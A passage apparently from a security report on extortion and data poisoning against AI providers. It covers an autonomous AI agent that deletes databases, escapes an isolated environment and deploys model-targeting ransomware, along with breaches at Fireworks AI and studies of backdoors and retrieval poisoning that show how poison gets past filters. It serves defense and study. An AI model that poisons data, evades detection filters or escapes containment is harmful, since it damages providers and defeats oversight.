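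The agent then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence that the agent had copied anything there. *Ransomware*, a tracker of such attacks by the security vendor WatchGuard, classes the incident as effectively a wiper, a program that destroys data. It attributes the permanent loss to the encryption algorithm, but anyone with the key could have reversed the encryption.

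A payment might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training text. The address does work, and it has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether JadePuffer's operator controlled it.

The victim could have confirmed the number in the note by counting the encrypted records. That would have shown that the sender knew what had happened to the database, but not that the sender could undo it. Asking the sender to decrypt one record would have been a much better test.

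Clark's evidence that an AI was in control is fairly strong. The agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds with a 15-line program that addressed the specific cause, and its throwaway code was full of comments explaining its choice of targets. It sent more than 600 distinct commands and programs in a short time. A person presumably still started it, and Clark had no access to its instructions.

### Was the server a decoy?

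Several details suggest that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a decoy of the kind security companies often set up to watch how attackers behave, though Clark never says whether it was. Sysdig recorded the agent's commands in detail. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen password file "inside the jail," which sounds like a monitored enclosure, and that it acted on "planted" text. Later in July, after Sysdig had published its findings, JadePuffer returned to the same server and got in through the same flaw. A real business that knew about the first break-in would probably have fixed the flaw.

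The database server probably belonged to a real company. Clark calls it the victim's production server and hides the names of its customer databases. Sysdig could see the attack on it because the agent sent its commands through the Langflow server. But Clark doesn't name the company, and The Decoder found no confirmation from the victim, the police or another security firm.

The first attack probably did real damage, but to ordinary business records rather than an AI model. The second targeted the machine that hosted the Langflow server. If that machine was a decoy, no business lost a model.

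### Ransomware aimed at model files

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent returned with ENCFORGE, ransomware that looks for about 180 file types, including model weights and checkpoints, vector indexes and training datasets in most of the common formats. Its help text explains how to add more types and gives as an example the small add-on files used to fine-tune a model. The list also covers some ordinary files, such as Apple documents and saved passwords, but I agree with Clark that the help text is good evidence of deliberate interest in AI systems.

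ENCFORGE encrypts parts of each file, which is faster than encrypting all of it. It encrypts the files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can reverse this. Unlike the program in the first attack, ENCFORGE lets the attacker restore the files if they have kept the private key.

In the ransom note, the attacker promises a decryption key within 48 hours of the victim making contact and threatens to delete the key permanently if the victim doesn't write within seven days. The note doesn't give a price. Its contact address is the same as in the first attack, which is Sysdig's best evidence that the same operator was behind both. ENCFORGE can't send files over a network, and Sysdig saw no sign of stolen data or a site for publishing it, so the attacker's only leverage was the encryption.

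The agent's first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed. It then wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes to escape the isolated environment it had broken into and reach the rest of the machine. The last script was meant to start the encryption and count the encrypted files, but Sysdig did not publish that count. The Hacker News concluded that the evidence shows that the agent attempted encryption, but not how many model or dataset files were affected. Sysdig reported no other victims.

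### What it costs to replace a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, including several training runs and the engineers' time. The report's introduction puts the cost at "upwards of $500,000," which treats the top of that range as the minimum. Clark doesn't say how many hours of computing or labor the estimate is based on, so other people can't check it.

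Clark also writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped." That is wrong if the provider has a backup of the weights, because the backup is the same model. Later in the report, Clark acknowledges that a backup returns the company to the point when it was made, and recommends keeping snapshots that an intruder can't change. In the conclusion, Clark writes only that encrypted models "often cannot" be restored. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, nevertheless repeated the estimate under a heading about costs "where backups do not help."

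The loss depends mainly on how much work the provider has done since its last clean copy. If a model costs C dollars to develop over T weeks of steady work, and the last copy is t weeks old, repeating the lost work costs roughly

C × t / T

Suppose the appliance stores' provider spends $200,000 over ten weeks on a fine-tuned model, and an intruder encrypts it on the last day.

| Last clean copy | Cost of repeating the lost work |
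|---|---|
| None | $200,000 |
| Four weeks old | $80,000 |
| One week old | $20,000 |
| One day old | About $3,000 |

If the intruder attacks after the provider has finished the model and copied it, the provider has no work to repeat. It still has to remove the intruder and restore the service, which may be expensive, but Clark's estimate includes neither cost.

Even without a backup, rebuilding can cost less than the original work. Clark notes that the computing for a single training run is fairly cheap and most of the money goes to experiments and the engineers who run them. A provider that still has its code and notes would not need to repeat the experiments that failed. It can also download a public base model again and rebuild a vector index from the original documents.

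The estimate may be too low for a provider that kept its only copy of the training data on the same server. The provider would have to reconstruct the data before training, and Clark gives no separate price for that. Old customer conversations might be impossible to replace.

Sysdig profits when companies worry about attacks like these, which is a reason to doubt its cost estimate, since it gives no calculation. Its technical account of ENCFORGE is easier to trust because it published enough detail for other researchers to identify and examine the program.

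### Corrupting files instead of encrypting them

An attacker can make files unusable without encrypting them. In September 2022, the security companies Cyderes and Stairwell described a new version of Exmatter, a tool that criminals linked to the BlackCat ransomware used to steal files. After sending files to the attackers' server, the tool could overwrite the beginning of one file with a piece of another. The attackers would then have the only intact copies, unless the victim had backups.

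Overwriting files instead of encrypting them has some advantages for a criminal. There is no encryption for researchers to break, and someone who rents ransomware from a developer for a share of the ransom could stop using it and keep all the money. Overwriting a file with a piece of another real file may also look less suspicious to security software than encryption does. But the feature seemed unfinished. Stairwell found that the tool could overwrite some files repeatedly and never get to others.

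Exmatter was an early sign that extortionists were interested in corrupting data. The corruption was meant to make files unusable, whereas poisoning is meant to make a system learn something false. A model file with its opening section overwritten would normally fail to load, so the provider would notice as soon as it tried to start the model.

The attacker also has to copy the files before corrupting them, and a model is much easier to copy than a large dataset. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send that in about three and a half minutes, but would need more than nine days to send a 100-terabyte training set. If an extortionist claims to hold the only copy of such a dataset, the provider can check whether close to that much data left its network.

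### Stolen art as training data

LunaLock, the group that threatened to give stolen art to AI companies for training, said it had both stolen and encrypted the Artists&Clients website's data. In a message on the site, reproduced by 404 Media, it threatened to publish data including the site's source code and users' personal details. It also urged users to contact the owners and insist that they pay.

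LunaLock aimed its threat about training at the artists. Many artists object to AI companies training on their work, so they had reason to press the owners even if the owners didn't care. The artists couldn't have checked whether LunaLock kept its word, because an artist usually can't tell from a model's output whether a particular picture was in its training data. A group that has promised to delete stolen pictures can still submit them later.

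A model trained on these genuine pictures would have learned accurately what the artists' work looks like, so this was not data poisoning. The training would have harmed the artists, who had not agreed to it, but the AI company would have received usable data, along with a possible legal problem. LunaLock would have been poisoning the data if, for example, it had given the pictures false captions so that a model learned to confuse one artist's style with another's.

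### The thefts at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that someone was using its internal login details. Later that month, intruders broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on October 24 they used that access to run their own programs on Fireworks' development machines.

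Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks found that customers' account and billing information had been affected, along with "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets are passwords and digital keys. The second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Notion, a maker of workplace software, told its users that the intruders had accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

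The intruders therefore had material they could have threatened to publish, but as of early December 2026, no ransom demand has become public. Greig (*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026) reports that investigators linked the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks connected the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking," in which criminals use stolen login details to run language models at someone else's expense. According to 杨 (*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026), the aim was to steal access and resell it on underground markets.

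Reselling stolen access may pay better than extortion. Google's investigators reported fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and some organizations had run up $1 million before they cut off the thieves. A reseller also has good reason to stay hidden, whereas an extortionist has to contact the victim. Still, someone may have made a ransom demand privately.

### Why silent alteration is hard to disprove

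Suppose the provider of the appliance stores' assistant learns that someone has broken in. The intruder sends a copy of an internal file as proof, claims to have changed ten training examples, and demands money for a list of them. The file proves that the intruder could read the provider's data, but not that they could change it, since many systems grant read and write permission separately.

The provider can disprove some claims that an intruder altered a model. If it recorded a cryptographic hash of the finished model before the break-in, and kept the hash where the intruder couldn't reach it, a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since. But the provider has to know when the break-in began, because a hash recorded after the intruder changed the file will match the altered version.

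Hashes are less useful for data that is supposed to change. Customers add ratings every day and the index takes in new documents, so the provider would expect the hashes to change even without tampering. If the intruder changed training examples before the provider trained the model on them, there is no clean version of the finished model to compare it with. The provider could train another model on data it trusts, but training involves random choices, so two runs rarely produce identical weights even on the same data.

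The provider might instead test how the model behaves. If it asks *n* questions chosen at random from those that customers normally ask, and finds no harmful answers, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to such questions is below

3 / n

After 10,000 clean answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could give up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also does not account for a backdoor whose trigger customers almost never type. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents with a backdoor behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared.

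For these reasons, companies tend to describe what they have found rather than promise that nothing has changed. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, reported in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets. The value of that finding depends on how complete the company's records were. Alarms can also fail. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), Uber's alerts did not go off when the Fireworks intruder read driver's license data from a system Uber had built for Fireworks.

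An intruder who has secretly altered data or models will find it hard to sell a list of the changes, because the provider can check that the listed changes are real but not that the list is complete. Even after paying, the provider would need to go back to data and models from before the break-in, and if it can do that, it doesn't need the list. The threat is strongest against a provider that has no trusted earlier copy or can't work out when the intruder arrived.

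Tampering has followed a theft from an AI provider in at least one documented case. Cursor, the code editor company, had given Fireworks a digital key. David reports that the key gave access to records of the work of Cursor's coding agents. The records still contained login details, which led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appearing in Cursor's add-on store. The intruder had changed software that programmers install, not a model or its training data, and there is no public sign of a ransom demand over it. It is unknown whether anyone has privately demanded money over secretly altered AI data.

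## Checking data before the system uses it

Removing false data from a finished model is expensive, so providers try to reject it before a model learns from it or looks it up. Checks on who wrote or changed a file work well against tampering, but checks on its content are much less reliable. In tests, content checks missed a lot of poisoned data when the attacker knew how the checks worked, and some also discarded many harmless items.

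### Limits on who can write

The simplest protection is to limit who can add or change data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a nonprofit security group, recommends keeping training data in separate areas and giving employees only the access they need. For example, an engineer who trains models may need to read the data but not change it. OWASP advises the same protection for documents the model retrieves when answering questions, since they also affect what it tells people.

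The appliance stores' provider could let store staff edit the return policies, let each manufacturer edit only its own manuals, and keep forum posts in a separate index. Someone who stole a manufacturer's password could then falsify that company's manuals but not the stores' return policies.

These limits don't stop people with write permission from adding false data. The saleswoman in RoyChowdhury and colleagues' test of Copilot needed no special access to save her false report. A provider that wants to learn from customers has to accept data from them, and a cap on each account's contributions can only force an attacker to use more accounts.

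### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A hash shows only whether a file has changed, but a digital signature also shows who approved it, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends both. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and the provider should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the provider should stop the run and look for changes.

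Signing every item in a huge dataset separately would be slow. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, combines signatures with a Merkle tree. Software hashes every item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. A change to any item changes the final hash, so the provider only has to sign the final hash. To check one item among 100 million, the provider needs 27 other hashes, because 27 doublings cover 100 million items.

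Hashes and signatures reveal changes to data, such as when an intruder alters a file after it was signed or a stranger buys an expired domain and replaces a picture there. They don't reveal whether the file was accurate when it was signed. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries issued in March 2026, likewise notes that these methods verify data only against its source.

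The NSA and its partners advise discarding any download that doesn't match its hash, but Carlini and colleagues found that this also rejects many pictures that websites have merely resized. Ordinary web pages usually have no signed original to compare with.

A provenance record lists where each item came from and who has changed it. It doesn't block anything by itself, but once someone finds a false item, the provider can use the record to find everything else from the same account or website. This helps much less if the attacker used a new account for every item. The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that an intruder can't quietly erase the evidence.

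It is hard to measure in a laboratory how much these records improve filtering. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a filter that used each passage's source. But they had assigned the sources themselves, and the source alone identified every poisoned passage, so they did not count the result as evidence that the filter could detect poisoning.

### Removing duplicates

Developers often remove repeated text because it can distort what a model learns. This also stops an attacker who pastes the same document into thousands of pages. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, and comparing vectors finds near copies. But an attacker can use a language model to word every copy differently, as Hu and colleagues did for their agent backdoor.

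Kumar and Sahaym tested a duplicate filter on the passages from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five passages for each question. The filter missed 67.8% of them. The five passages for each question all began with that question, which made them look more alike. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the filter missed 98.9%.

### 250 poisoned items among 100 million

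The other checks look for signs of poison in the data itself. They can miss poison or flag harmless items, and false alarms become a serious problem when poison is rare.

Suppose a dataset of 100 million items contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter catches 90% of the poison and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. It removes 225 poisoned items and leaves 25, but also removes about 100,000 good ones. This gives the filter a very low precision:

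precision = poisoned items flagged / all items flagged = 225 / 100,225 ≈ 0.2%

Only about one flagged item in 445 is poisoned. At one minute per item, a person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to check them. The provider could instead discard all the flagged items, since losing 0.1% of a pretraining set does little harm. The loss would matter more if the filter mostly removed unusual material, such as the only manuals for an old dishwasher.

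With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 good ones, the same filter would catch 90 and wrongly flag about five, for a precision of 95%. A filter can therefore score well on a small test set where poison is common, even if almost everything it flags in a real dataset, where poison is rarer, is a false alarm.

A stricter filter usually discards more good data. The table shows three settings of an invented filter on the 100 million items. The last column assumes that an attack needs 250 poisoned items however large the dataset is, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

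| Poison caught | False-positive rate | Poisoned items left | Good items discarded | Items to plant so that 250 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 125 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 25 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 or 3 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |

At the middle setting, the attacker has to plant ten times as many items, which is an obstacle when each one must get onto a website and past a crawler. The attacker would need about 63,000 web comments instead of 6,300, according to the estimate based on Graf and colleagues' survival rates.

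An attacker with a copy of the filter can avoid most of this extra work by writing 2,500 items, running the filter on them privately and planting only the 250 that pass. A language model can write the extra items cheaply, so a filter that anyone can download offers much less protection than its catch rate suggests.

### Outlier tests and review by another model

Statistical outlier tests flag items that differ from most of the data. One of the simplest tests measures perplexity, which exposes gibberish but is much less useful against fluent text. Kumar and Sahaym's test, which used the small language model GPT-2 to measure perplexity, missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages.

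*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) shows how hard it can be to find poison in fine-tuning data. The researchers tried to make the finished model reveal other people's training questions by adding 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 good ones, which were mostly mathematics problems with answers. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on some topic with a suitable question. In the most affected model, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of questions an attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%.

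Furukawa and Oprea tried three outlier detectors, each on the requests alone, the answers alone and both together. They also asked a language model to judge each example. They scored all ten combinations with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the poison that a filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that catches nothing. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't get a good score by flagging everything. Five of the ten combinations caught nothing. The best one caught 38.8% of the poison (its recall), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were actually poisoned (its precision), for an F1 of 0.378.

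Even that score probably overstates how well the detectors would work for a provider. Furukawa and Oprea set them to flag 2% of the examples, which was about the true share of poison, but a provider wouldn't know that share. The best detector also might not have stopped the attack, because it would have left about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, and in some tests 50 were enough for a strong effect.

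The language model's review did little better than flagging examples at random. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The review checked whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe and respected privacy, and the poisoned examples met those criteria when judged one at a time.

This is weaker evidence about false facts, because the poisoned examples contained no false statements. If the appliance stores' provider gave a reviewing model the official warranty terms, the model might well spot a forum post that contradicts them. But it would have nothing to check a claim against if no official document covered the subject.

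### TraceGuard

Poisoned items that look harmless individually may still be detectable as a group, because they have to push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to filter datasets of pictures paired with text. For example, if the same phrase accompanies many very different pictures, those pairs will be close together when software compares their text but far apart when it compares their pictures.

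TraceGuard calculates six such measurements and uses them to rank every item in five ways. It searches for items near the top of several rankings, then for uncommon phrases that those items share. It also sets the number of items to remove without needing the amount of poison as an input, whereas Furukawa and Oprea had to choose a fixed fraction to remove.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the good items. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the good items. For models trained on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was 1% or less in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

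Removing most of the poisoned data did not always stop an attack, because the few items a filter missed could be enough for it to succeed. In one case, the filter TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned data, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. When Li and colleagues removed all of the poisoned data, the rate fell to 1.55%.

They also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked, with mixed results:

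- Varying the wording of the poison made no difference to detection in two attacks, where TraceGuard still removed all of it.
- In a third attack, two alternative wordings cut the share removed to 12.7%. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.5%.
- Changing both pictures and text got 99% of the poison past the filter in one test. But these changes also weakened the attack, which succeeded only 8.1% of the time with no filter at all, compared with 87.4% before.

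So an attacker may have to choose between hiding poison and making it effective, though not always. TraceGuard also needs enough poison to form a pattern, which is a more serious problem for large datasets. In one attack, Li and colleagues tested four poison levels below 5% of the data, and TraceGuard missed the poison at all of them. The 250 items in the earlier example make up only 0.00025% of their dataset.

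TraceGuard also removes data from datasets that contain no poison. It discarded 5–10% of the data in such datasets when they came from a single source, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources. A provider therefore can't treat a large number of removals as evidence of an attack or as confirmation of an extortionist's claim.

### Why filters for retrieved passages fail in use

A retrieval filter checks the few passages the software has fetched for a question before the model reads them. Poison can make up half or more of those passages, a far larger share than in a training set. But the filter has to run on every question, including the vast majority that nobody has attacked. If a service answers a million questions a day from ten passages each, a 5% false-positive rate would remove half a million good passages daily.

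Published results for these filters are often close to perfect, but Kumar and Sahaym's October 2026 study suggests that many of those results depend on how researchers built the test. For example, each PoisonedRAG passage starts with a question, which is easy to detect but which an attacker can leave out. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, the software still fetched 93% of the planted passages, but the filters missed more of them.

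| Filter | Poison missed, with the question | Poison missed, without it | Good passages removed, with / without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |

RAGDefender and TrustRAG held up better because they look for groups of similar passages, although Chen and colleagues designed their more varied passages to defeat such filters.

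A filter can distinguish poisoned passages from good ones and still fail to remove them. Filters usually give each passage a suspicion score and remove those that score above a threshold the provider chooses. Suppose good passages score below 0.1 and poisoned ones about 0.9, so the provider sets the threshold at 0.5. If an attacker then rewrites the poisoned passages so that they score 0.3, they still score higher than every good passage, but the filter no longer removes any of them.

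A common benchmark measure, AUROC, would not reveal this failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example above, AUROC stays at 1.

Kumar and Sahaym observed nearly the same thing with a filter they had trained themselves. On medical text, it at first caught every poisoned passage and removed no good ones. But the poisoned passages were shorter, and the filter had learned to flag short passages. After the researchers padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words, the filter missed 98.6% of them, although its AUROC was still 0.953.

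Lowering the threshold until the filter removed 5% of good passages would have cut the share of poisoned passages it missed to 32.1%. But lengthening the poisoned passages and also deleting the question reduced AUROC to 0.503, which is about the same as random guessing, so no threshold would have made the filter effective.

Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defenses and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defense would actually use. Their own experiments were small, with 40 test questions for each of four document collections. They ran the original code for RAGDefender and TrustRAG but rebuilt most of the filters themselves.

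That test also showed that filtering can leave the model with nothing to answer from. For 86 of 100 questions, all five passages the software fetched were planted, and TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 questions. This kept the false claims from the model but turned an integrity attack into an availability attack, which could be just as useful to an extortionist.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by fetching ten passages instead of five. It removes near-duplicates, groups the remaining passages by similarity, and then removes one group, selected for being large, tightly clustered and close to the question. When five of the ten passages were planted, the attack's success rate with one small model fell from 77–87% to 2–8% across three sets of questions.

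An attacker who divided the five passages into two dissimilar groups did no better, succeeding 6% of the time. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the best five. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defense.

GuardRAG removes only groups of three or more passages, so it will probably miss an attack like CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage. It can also remove accurate passages because they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added several accurate passages that made the same point in different words, GuardRAG removed many of them, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. A provider's data could easily include such passages, for example if every store has its own page explaining the same return policy.

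### Holding new data back

A provider can quarantine new data by keeping it away from its models and indexes for a while. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend storing outside data on isolated machines, scanning it automatically and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. The scans have the weaknesses described above, but the delay gives other people time to notice false data.

Waiting before using new data works best where somebody already corrects mistakes. For example, a Wikipedia snapshot that excluded very recent edits would leave out many false ones that volunteers soon remove. The NSA guidance suggests freezing articles long enough for review before each snapshot, or copying them in random order so that an attacker can't time an edit. The agencies acknowledge that this depends on editors recognizing the false edits, and that subtle ones may look valid to a human reader.

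If the appliance stores' provider quarantined forum posts for two weeks, its moderators could delete a post giving a false return period before the assistant repeated it. An extortionist would also have to wait two weeks after planting a post to show that the attack worked. Once a demand arrived, the provider could stop releasing posts from quarantine.

A quarantine delays everything the assistant learns, including urgent news such as a safety recall. The provider could let official documents skip the wait, but then an attacker with a stolen staff account could skip it too. A long quarantine also wouldn't suit a company that retrains its model as often as Cursor does.

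### A guarantee by majority vote

A provider can limit the effect of poisoned data without detecting it by having several models vote. It splits its training examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and puts every question to all k models. The user gets the most common answer. The provider assigns each example to a group by a fixed rule, such as a hash of the example's text, so adding one example can't move the others. One poisoned example can therefore affect only one model.

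Suppose that without any poison, the leading answer would get *a* votes and the runner-up *b*. An attacker who plants m examples controls at most m models. The worst case is that all m would have voted for the leading answer and now vote for the runner-up. The leading answer then has a − m votes and the runner-up has b + m, so the leading answer still wins if

a − m > b + m, which means m < (a − b) / 2

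If 101 models would have split 80 to 21 without poisoning, the lead is 59 votes, and up to 29 poisoned examples can't change the winning answer, though that answer may still be wrong. The attacker's skill and the length of the examples make no difference. Exact copies of one example all join the same group, so they count only once.

To be safe from 250 poisoned examples, the top answer must lead by at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 100 million items among them would leave each with about 200,000, so each model would learn far less than one trained on everything. Answering a question would also take about 501 times as much computing as using a single model of the same size.

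The method is more practical for small fine-tuning sets. With 5,000 examples in 50 groups, each model learns from 100 examples, and up to 24 poisoned examples cannot change a unanimous answer. But the guarantee covers only the data that the provider split. If all 50 models start from the same backdoored base model, they may all give the same wrong answer. The software must also count matching answers, which is easy for a return period but difficult for a page of advice.

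A retrieval system can answer separately from each passage it fetches and then take a vote among the answers. This needs no extra training, but a system that fetches ten passages has to run the model ten times. The system also can't easily answer questions that require facts from two passages.

Each planted passage takes the place of a genuine one. If all ten genuine passages would have given the right answer, m planted passages leave 10 − m correct votes against m false ones, so the system can tolerate four planted passages. But many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. If only four of the ten do and the rest produce no vote, then in the worst case each planted passage displaces one of those four, and the system can tolerate only one.

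Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG, a defense that answers from separate passages and combines the results. When three of the ten passages were planted, the attack still succeeded 20–33% of the time across two models and three sets of questions. One likely reason is that too few of the seven genuine passages gave the right answer. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG did about as well as no defense. With five planted, the genuine passages no longer had a majority, and the attack succeeded 30–76% of the time.

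### The government guidance against the evidence

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is strongest on tampering. Its advice on access limits, hashes, signatures and ledgers would make it much harder for an intruder to change files unnoticed. The agencies acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

The agencies' advice to add more clean data is harder to defend. They suggest that enough clean data can "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it. That should help against attacks that degrade a whole model, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean text did not increase the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. The agencies could not have considered those experiments, which were published after the guidance.

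The agencies recommend trusting a claim from the open web only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker with a single site, but not a network like Pravda that publishes the same material on many sites. It would also reject true information that has only one source, such as a manufacturer's announcement of a new warranty. The developer also has to count the websites before removing duplicates, since afterwards every claim may appear only once.

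The agencies also recommend voting among several models. This method does have a mathematical basis, but they don't discuss how many models a provider would need. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that voting may be impractical where the risk is low because it requires extra resources.

The NSA guidance advises companies that buy a model or dataset to consider requiring the supplier to certify that it is free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate, because it would know of none. The guidance also asks for test results showing how well the supplier's filters work, which are more useful. Buyers should ask for the false-positive rate at the setting in use and for results against attackers who know the filter, because published evaluations often omit them.

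The agencies advise organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now. The appliance stores' provider can't fully follow this advice, because the base model it rents was almost certainly trained on web data. The provider can still control its fine-tuning examples and its index, which are small enough for people to review.

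## Detecting a corrupted system and restoring a clean one

When a planted document causes a wrong answer, a provider with good logs can find the document in seconds and delete it. False data that has shaped a model's weights is much harder to trace or remove, so recovery usually depends on a copy of the model saved before the attack. The provider will have one only if it keeps copies for longer than it takes to notice the problem.

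### An attack that goes unnoticed for 50 days

Suppose that on March 3, six new accounts start posting on the appliance stores' customer forum that a certain dishwasher's two-year warranty lasts only one year. The assistant's index takes in the posts overnight. The same accounts repeat the claim in conversations with the assistant, and the provider includes some of those conversations in its weekly fine-tuning data. On April 22, 50 days later, a customer complains that the assistant wrongly refused a repair.

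The provider could have noticed sooner by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions every night and investigating any answer that changed. But if the assistant has to know 20,000 facts and the set tests 500 of them, the chance that it covers this warranty is 2.5%, no matter how many nights the provider repeats it. Testing a different 500 each night would cover all 20,000 in 40 nights and would probably have revealed the false answer by about April 12.

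The provider should also keep the test questions secret, because an attacker who knows them can corrupt the system without changing its answers to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists private tests among the defenses against attackers who can influence training or test data.

A backdoored model could pass all 20,000 questions because, as *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes, it behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The model still learns the right answers to ordinary questions from the clean training examples, and the poison changes only its behavior when the trigger is present. Testing without the trigger therefore can't show how the model will answer when the trigger is there.

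Asking more test questions can expose a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possibilities. Some backdoors respond to a subject instead of an exact string, and ordinary questions about that subject might expose them.

### Alarms from traffic, files and actions

Monitoring software can also watch for changes in what people ask and what the assistant answers. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 warranty questions a day and normally tells 2% of those customers that their warranty has expired. That is 200 people, with a typical daily variation (standard deviation) of

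√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average goes off above 242. If 30 people a day ask about the dishwasher and all of them get the false answer, the total rises only to about 230, so the alarm doesn't go off. A separate count for each product would make the change obvious. But if the stores sell 5,000 products and each count has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day, staff will have to investigate about five false alarms a day.

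Six new accounts posting about this dishwasher in the same week might have attracted attention if the forum normally gets one such post a month. The provider could check whether the accounts share an internet address or a block of phone numbers. However, a safety recall would cause a similar burst, and a patient attacker could open the accounts months ahead and space out their posts.

File-integrity software recalculates the hashes of important files, perhaps every hour, and raises an alarm if one changes outside an approved release. It would catch an intruder who replaced the model's weights, but it would miss this attack because the posts arrived through a forum the provider chose to index, and the provider itself trained the model on the conversations.

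If the assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, software can check those actions against official records. For example, when the assistant rejects a warranty claim on a 14-month-old dishwasher, the software could look up the warranty and find that it lasts 24 months. This check would have raised an alarm at the first wrongly rejected claim. It also works against backdoors, because it doesn't depend on why the assistant acted. But the provider needs a record or rule to check each action against, and many actions, such as sending an email, have no single correct version.

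A provider can also check the passages its system retrieves for signs of poisoning. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that measures which words in each passage most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. In a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. It also identified the attacker's planted answer about 81% of the time, which would give an investigator a starting point.

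On a service that receives a million questions a day, 100 of them under attack, those rates would produce about 88 real alarms and 130,000 false ones, so the researchers recommend TRACE only as a first screening step. Accurate passages that agree can also set it off. In a small test on 17 questions whose genuine passages strongly agreed, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, and it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a provider that rents its model usually doesn't have.

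### Tracing an answer to a document

After the complaint on April 22, the provider has to find out whether the assistant repeated something it had looked up or made the mistake on its own. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes the records needed to do this. For every answer, the system saves the passages it found, the ones it gave to the model and their positions in the input, the complete input, and the answer. Without these records, the provider would have to ask the question again and hope that neither the index nor the model had changed.

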